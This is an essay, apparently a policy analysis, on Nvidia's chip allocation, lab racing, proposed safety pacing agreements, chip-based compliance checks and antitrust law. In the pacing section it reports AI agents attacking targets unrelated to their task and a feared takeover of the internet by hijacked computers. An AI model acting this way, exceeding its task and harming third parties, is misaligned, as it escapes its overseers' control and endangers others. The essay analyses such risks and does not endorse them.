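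A discount for only one lab can also lower or raise the risk of disaster. If it is so large that the other lab can barely compete, the favoured lab can win easily while spending heavily on safety, and the risk falls towards zero. A small discount often raises the risk. If safety is hard to combine with performance, helping the weaker lab brings the two labs closer together, and both skimp on safety. If safety and performance are easy to combine, helping the weaker lab is better, because a lab that falls far behind skimps on safety to keep up.

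Supporting a lab because it takes disasters more seriously can also backfire. Its rival may respond by cutting safety more than the careful lab can offset.

Jensen and colleagues got these results by solving many numerical examples, mostly with two labs that can't enter or leave the race. The result for very large discounts also assumes that labs want better AI only to beat each other. A lab that wanted powerful AI sooner for its own sake might spend the discount on speed. Nvidia's support for OpenAI is large but not enough to drive out Google, which makes its own chips, so it falls in the range where a discount could reduce safety.

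### Paying to keep chips from a rival

So far, labs have wanted chips only to use them, but a lab may also want to keep them from its rivals. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) shows how a seller can profit from that second motive.

Suppose a supplier has one large cluster of chips to sell, and three labs want it. Each would gain 10 from having the cluster and lose 8 if a rival had it. A lab would pay up to 18 for the cluster, because buying it also avoids the loss of 8. The supplier can earn more by selling to nobody. It tells the labs that if one of them refuses to pay, a rival will get the cluster. Each lab then pays up to 8 to prevent this, and the supplier collects 24. With only two labs, it would collect just 16 and would rather sell for 18. In general, the supplier earns more by keeping the good if every possible buyer's gain would be smaller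 than the combined harm to the others.

Their main example was Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles from the Soviet Union. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles but didn't want anyone else to buy them. As Ukraine gave up its nuclear weapons, it received American aid that included $350 million for dismantling them in 1994, and Russia reportedly cancelled about $900 million of its debts.

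The supplier's threat works only if the supplier has one indivisible item, everybody believes it will carry out the threat, and the buyers can't pay each other. Nvidia fits these conditions poorly because it sells millions of chips and would lose enormous revenue by withholding them. The buyers' side of the model applies more easily. When supply is fixed, every chip a lab buys is one that its rivals can't have. The lab pays nothing extra for this benefit at Nvidia's fixed price, which could encourage it to order more chips than it needs.

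### What labs did in 2025 and 2026

The timing of the largest chip deals looks like a race. OpenAI's plans with Nvidia and AMD, and Anthropic's with Google and Nvidia, all came between September and November 2025.

Growing demand would have produced much the same pattern. Anthropic's revenue, for example, had surged shortly before it rented SpaceX's data centre. A lab that can't serve its paying customers needs more chips even if it has no rivals. Anthropic's earlier caution about signing contracts also suggests it didn't automatically match OpenAI's orders.

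OpenAI reacted more clearly to rivals' models. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would bring forward some of its releases. In December 2025, shortly after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT, delaying other projects. A wide spread of Nvidia's chips explains neither case well, because DeepSeek had few chips by American standards and Google trained Gemini 3 on its own TPUs.

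A lab's own chip supply can affect its releases more directly. In February 2025 Altman said OpenAI was releasing GPT-4.5 first to subscribers on its most expensive plan because it had run out of GPUs. Labs with more chips can release a finished model to more users sooner, whatever their rivals are doing.

Competition also appears to affect safety work. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers days to examine new models, down from months. People familiar with the testing blamed pressure to release models quickly, while OpenAI said that automated tests had made the process more efficient. That month OpenAI published a safety policy that let it relax its requirements if another lab released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change and judge that it didn't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm.

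This is reasonable evidence that a rival's release can change a lab's conduct, but much weaker evidence that a rival's chips can, because months or years pass between a chip order and a finished model. To distinguish the two effects, a researcher would need to know when each large cluster began operating and how long each lab tested its models before and after that date.

### The case for several rivals

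Competition can also improve safety, because customers don't want products that embarrass or harm them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that provides a language model to several competing firms, which build products on it. Competition generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little, because the firms keep part of the benefit. A frontier lab is in the provider's position when it sells access to its models, so the finding that competition raises safety investment applies less to the labs than to the firms that buy that access.

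The effect of competition on safety also depends on the kind of harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead companies to spend heavily on preventing many ordinary accidents, since a safer product is often a better one. But it also argues that frontier companies neglect research into unlikely catastrophes. Customers can leave a lab whose model gives bad medical advice, but after a catastrophe it would be too late to switch.

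The Civitas Institute, which favours a competitive market, says customers need to understand the risks of each product. They can compare labs only if there are several, and labs have some reason to expose each other's faults. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for dangerous behaviour and published the results.

Rival firms can also hold back from racing at full speed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that repeatedly choose how fast to develop AI. The threat of a future race can lead both to hold back now, but this isn't guaranteed, because racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research advances quickly.

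A single leader would have nobody to race, but others would find it harder to catch its mistakes. Konwinski (2026) warns in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that scientists increasingly need permission from a few people at private companies to work at the frontier, and considers this bad for safety as well as innovation. The models that favour one dominant lab mostly leave out the difficulty of catching mistakes. In these models, a lab can achieve safety once it has enough resources, but a real lab may not know what it has overlooked.

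AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* proposes a compromise in which each stage of the supply chain has a single, separate company. The one lab would have no direct rivals, but a chip maker or another supplier could still slow it down if it became worried. Nvidia comes close to being the single company for chips, but it would have to be willing to slow its own customers, even though it earns more when they buy more and its investments and guarantees give it a stake in their growth.

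## Does the supplier help or hinder safety agreements among labs?

A worried chip maker could slow the labs, but the labs could also agree among themselves to slow down. Like a cartel, such an agreement is weak because each member gains by breaking it while the others keep to it. In *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), the economist George Stigler argued that a cartel's survival depends on how quickly its members can detect secret cheating. Cartels also tend to last longer when they have few members in similar positions, and when they can punish cheating.

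An example with invented numbers shows how these conditions combine. Suppose labs under an agreement earn a total of 60 a month. A lab that secretly speeds up takes half of each rival's earnings until the others notice. The agreement then collapses, and the race lowers every lab's earnings by a third for as long as the agreement would have lasted. The last two columns show how many more months the agreement would have to last to make cheating unprofitable.

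| | Monthly gain from cheating | Monthly loss after discovery | Discovery after 3 months | Discovery after 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two equal labs | 15 | 10 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| One of five equal labs | 24 | 4 | 18 | 6 |
| A lab earning 45, against one earning 15 | 7.5 | 15 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| A lab earning 15, against one earning 45 | 22.5 | 5 | 13.5 | 4.5 |

A lab is more tempted to cheat when it has many rivals or is behind. Faster detection cuts the temptation by two thirds in every row. The example counts only earnings, but labs that fear a catastrophe have a further reason to keep the agreement.

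### How a wider spread of chips changes the odds

Each additional lab with enough chips to reach the frontier is another company that has to join a safety agreement. Nvidia's support for neoclouds adds fewer such labs than it might seem to, because much of the neoclouds' capacity goes to labs already at the frontier.

Spreading chips more widely among labs could make a safety agreement easier to reach by putting the labs in more similar positions. Without an agreement, though, it could make them race harder, since in some models of racing, labs cut corners when the lead is narrow.

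Spreading chips across many cloud providers could make a lab's work either easier or harder for outsiders to see. A lab that rents from six providers can divide its work so that none of them sees all of it. But each provider at least knows how many chips the lab rents from it, whereas only Google knows how it uses the TPUs in its own data centres.

Punishing a lab that breaks an agreement is harder when chips are widely spread, because a lab that loses one supplier can go to another. On balance, a wide spread probably makes agreements harder to keep, though it matters less than whether a few particular companies refuse to join.

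### The pacing dispute

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for such an agreement in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026). He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to its task, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

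His plan has three steps:

- Each lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can inspect training as well as finished models.
- Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The evaluators would do the detection in the example above. Amodei stressed that pacing doesn't mean halting training, and argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if labs used it to improve alignment.

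*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, and *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) adds Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. The heads of four of the five large American labs therefore supported the idea in some form. The exception was Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who did not want to join an "AI OPEC", according to *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely* (Hoffman, 2026). Meta's lab had about 16 percent of the five labs' computing power at the end of 2025, which is too much for the others to ignore.

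Karpf agreed that commercial racing is dangerous but objected to letting Anthropic decide the race's pace while it was winning and preparing to sell shares. The objection has some force, because the leader gives up the least if the race is frozen. In the example, the leader also has the least reason to cheat. Although the proposal was convenient for Anthropic, that doesn't make it insincere. A lab in second place would have been less credible proposing it, since rivals could say it only wanted time to catch up.

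### What Huang said, and what Nvidia stood to lose

When CBS News asked Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, that autumn whether AI should slow down, he answered, "We should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else," according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. He added that Nvidia would never ship an unsafe product. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, contrasted this with his remark a few weeks earlier that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control.

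Huang went further in an interview with Ezra Klein of the New York Times on 23 September. He told Klein that if labs said they had no way to contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down" (TechSpot, *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut*, 2026).

Huang's remarks are more consistent than they look. He thought a lab should stop if it had lost control and otherwise go as fast as it could. He saw no place for a joint slowdown among labs that were still in control.

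One reason he gave was that safety is an engineering problem, which labs can solve by isolating and testing their systems. According to 华尔街见闻, he told Klein that Nvidia devotes 80 percent of its research and development effort to verification, while AI labs devote about 80 percent to capability and 20 percent to safety. He said the labs should gradually reverse this ratio. He also said that labs are free not to release a product and that existing laws make them liable for damage. In July he had warned that overreaction could slow the adoption of AI and weaken America's competitive position (Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026)).

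Huang supported some oversight. In June he had accepted a need for some regulation and safety standards in an interview with Boak (2026), *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says society needs 'new social norms'*. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reports that he backed auditors for AI labs, and Huxiu reports that he backed cooperation with China on safety. His ratio would also slow the labs considerably. If a lab with a fixed budget reduced capability's share from 80 percent to 20 percent, it would cut its capability work by three quarters, which is probably more than Amodei was asking for.

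Nvidia had much to lose from a slowdown. It had promised its suppliers $390 billion by the end of October, and it needed customers for what those suppliers make. It also stood to gain from Huang's preferred remedy, faster work on containing and monitoring AI. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he would cut off customers*, pointed out that Nvidia was building a team to sell tools for this work, and that wider use of AI agents means more chip sales. Huang made a similar accusation against the labs, suggesting that their alarm about AI-driven cyberattacks was also a sales pitch (Hsiao 2026, *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs*).

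A slowdown might cost Nvidia less than this implies, because labs could still use their chips to serve customers or do safety research while they held back on capability. A commercial motive also doesn't make Huang's argument wrong. The weak point in his argument is that he treated each lab's decision separately. A lab can hold back its own product, as he said, but if it does so alone, a less careful rival may overtake it. Telling each lab to behave responsibly doesn't solve that problem, which an agreement is meant to address.

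Huang's resignation in November leaves it unclear whether Nvidia still holds these views.

### What would a limit measure?

By then the labs had begun to discuss what an agreement would limit. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators and a pacing rule. It would also include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with no human check. Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators, and a White House accord had recommended similar steps for the industry.

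On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* to limit how capable AI becomes relative to people. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested basing such limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Better models have lower perplexity, and a model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8.

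However, perplexity leaves out much of what makes a model capable. A limit on perplexity could push labs towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. This can make a model much better at hacking or programming without making it better at predicting text.

Nvidia could police a cap on computing power more easily than a cap on capability, because it can count the chips it sells to a lab but can't measure a model's perplexity or its skill at hacking. However, computing power would be a poorer guide to danger, because labs keep finding ways to get more from the same chips. Limits on capability leave most of the checking to evaluators inside the labs.

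### Do labs stay quiet to protect their chip supply?

If Nvidia dislikes talk of a slowdown, a lab that depends on its chips might decide to say nothing. No public document or named witness shows that a lab held back a safety warning because of its chip supply. The closest thing to direct evidence is about purchases. Jonathan Ross, who then ran Groq, a chip start-up that competed with Nvidia, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that customers were afraid Nvidia would delay their orders if they bought from someone else.

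Anthropic's experience counts against the claim. It has long campaigned for tighter controls on chip exports to China, which would reduce Nvidia's sales. In May 2025, Nvidia publicly accused Anthropic of telling "tall tales" about chip smuggling, but that November it agreed to invest in the lab. In January 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

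Anthropic uses TPUs and Trainium as well as Nvidia's chips, so being outspoken is less risky for it. OpenAI and SpaceX rely more on Nvidia. Most of Nvidia's guarantees support OpenAI's data centres, and SpaceX's clusters run almost entirely on Nvidia's chips. Altman and Musk supported pacing despite this reliance.

This makes it unlikely that fear of Nvidia keeps the largest labs quiet about pacing, but it is weak evidence about smaller ones. A start-up waiting for its first big cluster has much less bargaining power, and nobody would notice its silence. Criticising Nvidia's allocation is also riskier than supporting a slowdown, because it could offend Nvidia more directly. Better evidence would be internal messages showing that a company dropped a statement to protect its chip supply, or order records showing that deliveries slipped after executives spoke out.

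Huang may have given labs another reason to stay silent about safety failures. In October he said he would stop supplying a customer that was building unsafe AI. A lab that takes this seriously may fear losing its chips if it reports that one of its models has escaped control, and safety agreements depend on honest reporting. The threat was probably too vague to have much effect.

### Selling chips only on safety terms

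A supplier could help an agreement by making safety a condition of sale. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and was then running the lab Inflection, proposed this in September 2023. He told the *Financial Times* that the United States should require every buyer of Nvidia's chips to accept at least the voluntary commitments that seven companies had made at the White House that July. These included having experts test models before release and developing ways to mark AI-generated content. Inflection was one of the seven companies, and Nvidia had invested in it.

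Attaching safety terms to chip sales is appealing because the terms would apply even to companies that would never join an agreement. Labs wouldn't have to persuade Zuckerberg, because Meta would have to accept the terms to get its chips. Each buyer would deal separately with the supplier, so adding a lab wouldn't make a deal harder to reach.

Nvidia already screens some customers. In 2025 it introduced a list of approved buyers in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, and more than half of its previous customers in the region lost clearance, according to Dina. But screening buyers is much easier than monitoring how they use the chips for the next five years.

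Huang's October promise to cut off buyers who build unsafe AI came closest to Suleyman's idea. He called the case hypothetical and said Nvidia would talk to the customer first, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI* (2026). He also said there was "a limit to the judgment we apply" to how other companies use a general-purpose technology. He didn't say what would count as unsafe or who would decide. A penalty deters labs only if they know what triggers it, so his promise was closer to a statement of principle than to an enforcement policy.

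### Could the chips check for themselves?

A signed sales contract isn't proof that the buyer is complying with it. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes how chips could help verify compliance. Each chip would occasionally save a short fingerprint of the model it was training, and the lab would keep records of its training runs. Inspectors would then compare the fingerprints from a random sample of chips with the lab's records, and repeat small parts of the training to check that the records were genuine.

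Inspectors wouldn't need to examine many chips. Suppose a lab has a million chips and secretly uses 50,000 of them, or 5 percent, for a forbidden run. If every chip in that run carries an incriminating fingerprint, the chance that a random sample of 60 chips includes at least one is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95 percent.

If the run uses only 5,000 chips, inspectors need a sample of about 600 for the same chance. They also need a register of all the chips, because they can't sample a chip that isn't listed. Nvidia's sales records would be the natural starting point for that register. The method would probably work less well for reinforcement learning, in which chips spend much of their time generating text, as they do when serving customers.

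Nvidia has objected strongly to some kinds of built-in control. David Reber, its chief security officer, argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025) that a hidden way to disable a chip is a weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. He compared it to the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption device that gave the government a backdoor and had security flaws. He also warned that such features would damage trust in American technology. Chinese officials had questioned Nvidia about suspected backdoors only days earlier, so its sales were at risk.

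Reber's argument is strong against a remote off switch but weaker against a record that stays on the chip until an inspector reads it with the owner's knowledge. Such a record could still reveal trade secrets, and it would be useful only if the lab could not alter it. Nvidia has accepted some monitoring. In December 2025 it announced optional software that lets data-centre operators track the location and condition of their own chips, but a lab that wanted to avoid detection could choose not to install it.

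### Why cutting off a lab might not work

Nvidia could make a fragile agreement much stronger by refusing to sell to labs that inspectors catch cheating, if losing the chips hurt those labs enough. In the five-lab example, inspections that catch cheating after three months deter it only if the agreement has at least 18 months left to run. If losing Nvidia's chips lowered a cheating lab's payoff by another 8 a month, 6 months would be enough.

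Cutting off a lab's supply of new chips would weaken it only gradually, because it would keep the chips it already had. A lab that would otherwise have quadrupled its computing power in a year, as OpenAI did in 2025, would have 71 percent of the computing power it had planned after three months, half after six months and a quarter after a year. A cut-off might therefore act too slowly to stop a dangerous training run already under way.

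A penalty applied through Nvidia's chip supply would hurt some labs far more than others. Google trains Gemini on its own TPUs, and Anthropic could shift work to TPUs and Trainium, while SpaceX has no comparable alternative. Because the penalty would have little effect on Google, its rivals would have a reason to reject the whole agreement. To treat the labs alike, Nvidia would need Google, Amazon, AMD and Broadcom to apply the same terms. TSMC makes chips for all of them and would be harder to avoid, but it knows much less than they do about the chips' end users.

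Labs can also rent chips, as Anthropic did when it rented most of a data centre from SpaceX. A lab that Nvidia refused to supply could therefore go to a cloud company, or sublet servers from a start-up that has more than it needs. To prevent this, Nvidia would have to make every cloud company pass its terms on to tenants and turn away any tenant that broke them. It has most influence over the neoclouds whose sites it guarantees and least over hyperscalers with chips of their own.

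Nvidia would also have to be willing to enforce the terms. During a shortage, enforcement could cost it little, because other customers would buy the chips that the excluded lab had ordered. Once chips are plentiful, Nvidia would lose sales whenever it cut off a lab. The recent fall in chip rents suggests that enforcement may not stay cheap.

Even in a shortage, Nvidia would find it hard to punish OpenAI for breaking a safety agreement, because its investment and guarantees give it a stake in the lab's survival. A threat to cut off OpenAI is therefore hard to believe, and the other labs know this. Nvidia's financing helps it keep its customers but makes it less able to enforce an agreement among them.

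### When is a safety agreement illegal?

An effective safety agreement among labs could still break competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among rivals to improve their products more slowly looks like one.

Four consumers made that argument in a class action filed on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business in a federal court in California, seeking triple damages and an injunction. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports rather than leaked documents. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance, but doesn't allege that their safety concerns are fake.

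The plaintiffs emphasize Amodei's statement that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, which they say shows that the companies knew the legal risk. Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

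Lehane's statement is more useful to the plaintiffs than the essay is. Under the Supreme Court's *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), showing that companies behaved alike isn't enough, because each may have acted independently. Weeks of joint work prove contact, but the labs may have been comparing test methods rather than agreeing on a speed limit.

If the labs did reach a safety agreement, good intentions might not protect them from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered an engineers' society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society defended by arguing that low bids would produce unsafe buildings. The court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. The carmakers had held back a technology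 that made cars cleaner, whereas the labs would say they were holding back a dangerous one. But the labs, like the carmakers, would be rivals agreeing to limit technical progress.

Huang told Klein that he had never heard a chief executive ask for a waiver of competition and product-liability law to control his own company's pace (华尔街见闻). He was right that a lab needs no waiver to slow down by itself, but Amodei was concerned about labs slowing down jointly. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse and proposed another way to structure safety talks.

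Much useful cooperation probably needs no antitrust exemption. In *AI & Antitrust* (2021), Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined proposals such as joint research and mutual auditing, mainly under European law, and suggested ways to reduce conflict with competition rules. The table gives a rough ranking under American law.

| Arrangement | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| A lab sets its own limits and would keep them whatever its rivals did | Low |
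| Labs jointly ask the government for rules | Low, because the law protects petitioning |
| Labs share test methods and reports of incidents | Fairly low, if they leave out launch dates and chip orders |
| An independent body sets a safety standard | Moderate, and higher if the standard shuts out a competitor |
| Nvidia decides alone to sell only on safety terms | Moderate, because it is dominant |
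| Labs agree on a common speed limit | High |
| Labs use Nvidia to arrange the same limit | High |

Rivals that coordinate through a common supplier can still break antitrust law. American courts call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The retailer Toys "R" Us lost such a case in 2000 after it had persuaded toymakers to limit what they sold to discount warehouses by assuring each of them that the others were doing the same. Nvidia would run a similar risk if it told each lab that its rivals had accepted a limit on chips. The risk would be lower if Nvidia chose its terms alone and announced them to everyone, although a dominant supplier has less freedom than others to refuse customers.

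Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the US government can sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors and give companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. It used this power in 2020 to let makers and distributors of medical supplies coordinate during the pandemic. A similar AI agreement could include chip makers and cloud companies as well as labs, but officials would have to find that it was needed for national defence and would have to supervise the meetings.

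## What have competition authorities done about chip allocation?

Competition authorities in the United States, France and China have been investigating Nvidia for years, but none is known to have made a final decision about how the company allocates its chips.

| Authority | Subject | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department | Nvidia's deals, its stakes in other companies and its treatment of buyers | Still investigating in November 2026 |
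| US Justice Department | The Groq licence and the purchase of Hugging Face | Asking questions in September and October 2026 |
| Autorité de la concurrence, France | Nvidia's conduct as a supplier of AI chips | Close to finishing its investigation in July 2026 |
| State Administration for Market Regulation, China | Nvidia's compliance with conditions on the Mellanox merger | Preliminary finding against Nvidia in September 2025 |

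The American investigation began under President Biden and partly concerns whether Nvidia pressured chip buyers, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Semafor reported in mid-November that the investigation was separate from the inquiries into Megaspeed and the server maker Supermicro, and that there was no sign of criminal charges against Nvidia.

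Most of the investigations in the news since then are about exports to China and what Nvidia told its investors. *Nvidia stock soars 30% on Jensen Huang's return as CEO* (Ma, 2026) lists inquiries by the Securities and Exchange Commission, California's attorney general and Congress. Huang, who described the queue, has been in charge of it again since 23 November, when Nvidia's board reinstated him about a week and a half after he left.

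The head of investigations at France's competition authority said in July that they were "nearing the end of the investigation" into Nvidia but gave no date for a ruling (Stanciuc, 2026, *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). The case grew out of a raid on Nvidia's French offices in September 2023. In a 2024 study of generative AI, the authority warned about the industry's dependence on CUDA and about Nvidia's investments in cloud providers such as CoreWeave. If the investigators bring charges, Nvidia can respond before a separate board decides, and the board can fine it up to 10 percent of its worldwide sales. The authority also hosted a meeting of G7 competition officials on 4 December 2026 about the key inputs for AI (Autorité de la concurrence, 2026, *La France accueille le Sommet des autorités de concurrence du G7*).

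### What the Justice Department is looking for

The Justice Department took responsibility for antitrust investigations of Nvidia in June 2024, when it and the FTC divided the big AI companies between them. That September, Bloomberg reported that officials were worried that Nvidia penalised buyers who didn't use its chips exclusively. They were also asking whether customers who bought only from Nvidia, or bought its complete systems, got better prices and supply.

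Nvidia also allegedly charged customers more for networking equipment (the switches, cards and cables that join thousands of servers into one cluster) if they bought accelerators from AMD or Intel. Delivery dates alone wouldn't reveal such a penalty, just as they wouldn't reveal that Intel had withheld information.

Nvidia replied that it wins on merit and that customers can choose whatever suits them best. It also said the department had not subpoenaed it.

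Nvidia has since hired Jonathan Ross, one of the few people to say publicly that its customers feared such penalties. In a deal reported at $20 billion, Nvidia licensed the technology of Ross's company, Groq, and hired its top executives. The Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia chose this arrangement to avoid a merger review, according to *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (Stanciuc, 2026). Companies must notify the government before a large merger, but usually not before taking a non-exclusive licence or hiring someone.

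### China's conditions on the Mellanox merger

Nvidia became a major seller of networking equipment in April 2020, when it bought the Israeli company Mellanox for about $7 billion. China approved the merger on conditions that were to last at least six years. Nvidia had to keep supplying Chinese customers with its GPUs and Mellanox's equipment on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. It couldn't make customers buy the two together, or give worse prices or service to those who bought only one. It also had to keep its products compatible with those of other companies.

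From 2022, American export controls stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips in China. Nvidia designed weaker versions for Chinese customers, and later rules restricted some of those too. Nvidia could not sell Chinese buyers the same products as everyone else without breaking American law.

China opened its investigation in December 2024, a week after the United States tightened its export controls again. It announced the preliminary finding in September 2025, during trade talks with the United States, without saying which condition Nvidia had broken. Nvidia said it complied with the law. The timing suggests China was using the case partly as a bargaining tool, and the announcement provides almost no evidence about how Nvidia treats its customers. The conditions are more useful to other regulators because they are the most detailed supply duties any authority has imposed on Nvidia.

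### Why regulators opposed the purchase of Arm

In September 2020 Nvidia agreed to buy Arm for $40 billion. The British company designs basic processor architectures and licenses them to companies such as Apple, Qualcomm and Amazon, many of which compete with one another. Arm sold no chips of its own at the time, so it had no reason to want any customer to fail. Nvidia was a customer too and competed with several of the others.

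The FTC sued in December 2021 to block Nvidia's acquisition of Arm. It argued that Nvidia could use Arm to weaken competitors in processors for cloud data centres, advanced networking cards and chips for driver-assistance systems. This argument applies foreclosure theory to a merger. Suppose Arm earns a $20 royalty on each chip a rival sells, and Nvidia earns a $500 profit on each competing chip it sells. If Arm gives the rival worse terms and the rival sells 100 fewer chips, Arm loses $2,000. An independent Arm would get nothing in return, but if Nvidia owned Arm, it would come out ahead if more than 4 of those 100 buyers switched to its chip. In general, foreclosure is profitable when the share of lost customers who switch to Nvidia is larger than the royalty divided by Nvidia's profit per chip.

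The FTC also had a concern that doesn't depend on this sum: Arm's customers told Arm about their future products so that it could help with the designs, and they might have stopped if Nvidia could see the information. Nvidia promised to keep licensing Arm's designs to everyone, but the British competition authority doubted that such promises would work. Nvidia and Arm's owner, SoftBank, abandoned the deal in February 2022, so no court ruled on the theory.

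The same theory doesn't fit Nvidia's chip sales to frontier labs, because Nvidia has no frontier lab of its own that could take business from a customer left short of chips. But Nvidia's recent deals are making the comparison closer. In September 2026 it agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. Developers who use other companies' chips also share and find models there, so Hugging Face is in something like Arm's old position. Stan reports that Justice Department officials have asked whether Nvidia could use the platform to hurt rivals. Nvidia has promised to keep it open. Nvidia is also in talks about taking over or investing more in Reflection AI, which makes open models. If Nvidia bought a company whose models competed with those of its chip customers, it would have some reason to favour that company when chips were short.

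### When may a dominant supplier refuse?

Until Nvidia owns such a business, a customer that gets too few chips has to rely on the general rules for dominant companies. In the United States, these rules give it little help. The Supreme Court said in *United States v. Colgate* (1919) that a company may generally choose its customers, as long as it isn't trying to create or maintain a monopoly. In the main exception, *Aspen Skiing* (1985), a company that owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen stopped offering a joint ticket with the fourth and wouldn't sell its rival tickets even at full price. The court ruled against the company because it had ended a profitable arrangement and seemed willing to lose money to hurt a competitor. The court later described the case as close to the limit of when a company can be held liable.

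European law puts more duties on a dominant supplier, and one European case is about a shortage. During the oil crisis of 1973–74, BP cut deliveries to ABG, a Dutch buying group, by much more than it cut deliveries to its regular customers. The European Commission decided that BP had abused a dominant position, reasoning that a supplier must share scarce oil fairly. The Court of Justice overturned the decision in 1978. BP had ended its supply contract with ABG a year before the crisis, and the court held that it could put regular customers ahead of an occasional one. The ruling helps Nvidia if Nvidia favours long-standing buyers, but helps it less if Nvidia moves a new neocloud ahead of them.

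| Conduct | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a new customer | Almost always lawful | Unlawful if the product is indispensable and the refusal would eliminate competition without good reason |
| Cutting off a regular customer | Usually lawful, unless the supplier gives up profit to exclude a rival | Suspect if the customer's orders are ordinary |
| Charging some buyers less | Can be unlawful if it harms competition | Can be unlawful if it puts other buyers at a competitive disadvantage |
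| Delivering more to some buyers in a shortage | Usually lawful | Usually lawful if the supplier has an objective reason |
| Supplying only buyers who avoid rivals | Unlawful if it closes enough of the market | Usually unlawful if it could exclude equally efficient rivals |

The Robinson-Patman Act, the American statute on price discrimination, wouldn't help a customer who pays the same price but waits longer. Contract law comes closer to a general rule for rationing. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly all American states have adopted, a seller whose capacity falls because of certain unforeseen events must divide its supply among its customers in a "fair and reasonable" way. The rule covers orders the seller has already accepted, and a boom in demand is unlikely to count as such an event.

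### Spreading chips or rewarding loyalty

Spreading chips across many buyers is hard to challenge under these rules because it excludes nobody. A hyperscaler could complain that Nvidia had filled 60 percent of its order and all of a neocloud's, but it would still have to show harm to competition. Nvidia could answer that it was helping more cloud companies compete. Even if Nvidia's real aim were to keep hyperscalers from becoming too powerful as customers, that isn't illegal in itself.

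The case would be very different if Nvidia delivered less to customers because they bought from AMD. In *Lorain Journal v. United States* (1951), an Ohio newspaper refused to print advertisements from businesses that also advertised on a local radio station. The Supreme Court ruled that this was an illegal attempt to keep a monopoly. United Brands lost a European case in 1978 after it stopped supplying its Chiquita bananas to a Danish distributor that had taken part in a campaign for a competing brand. A supplier can break these rules without a written contract. Dentsply, which had 75 to 80 percent of the American market for artificial teeth by revenue, lost a case in 2005 because it refused to let its dealers add competing brands, even though the dealers were free to leave at any time.

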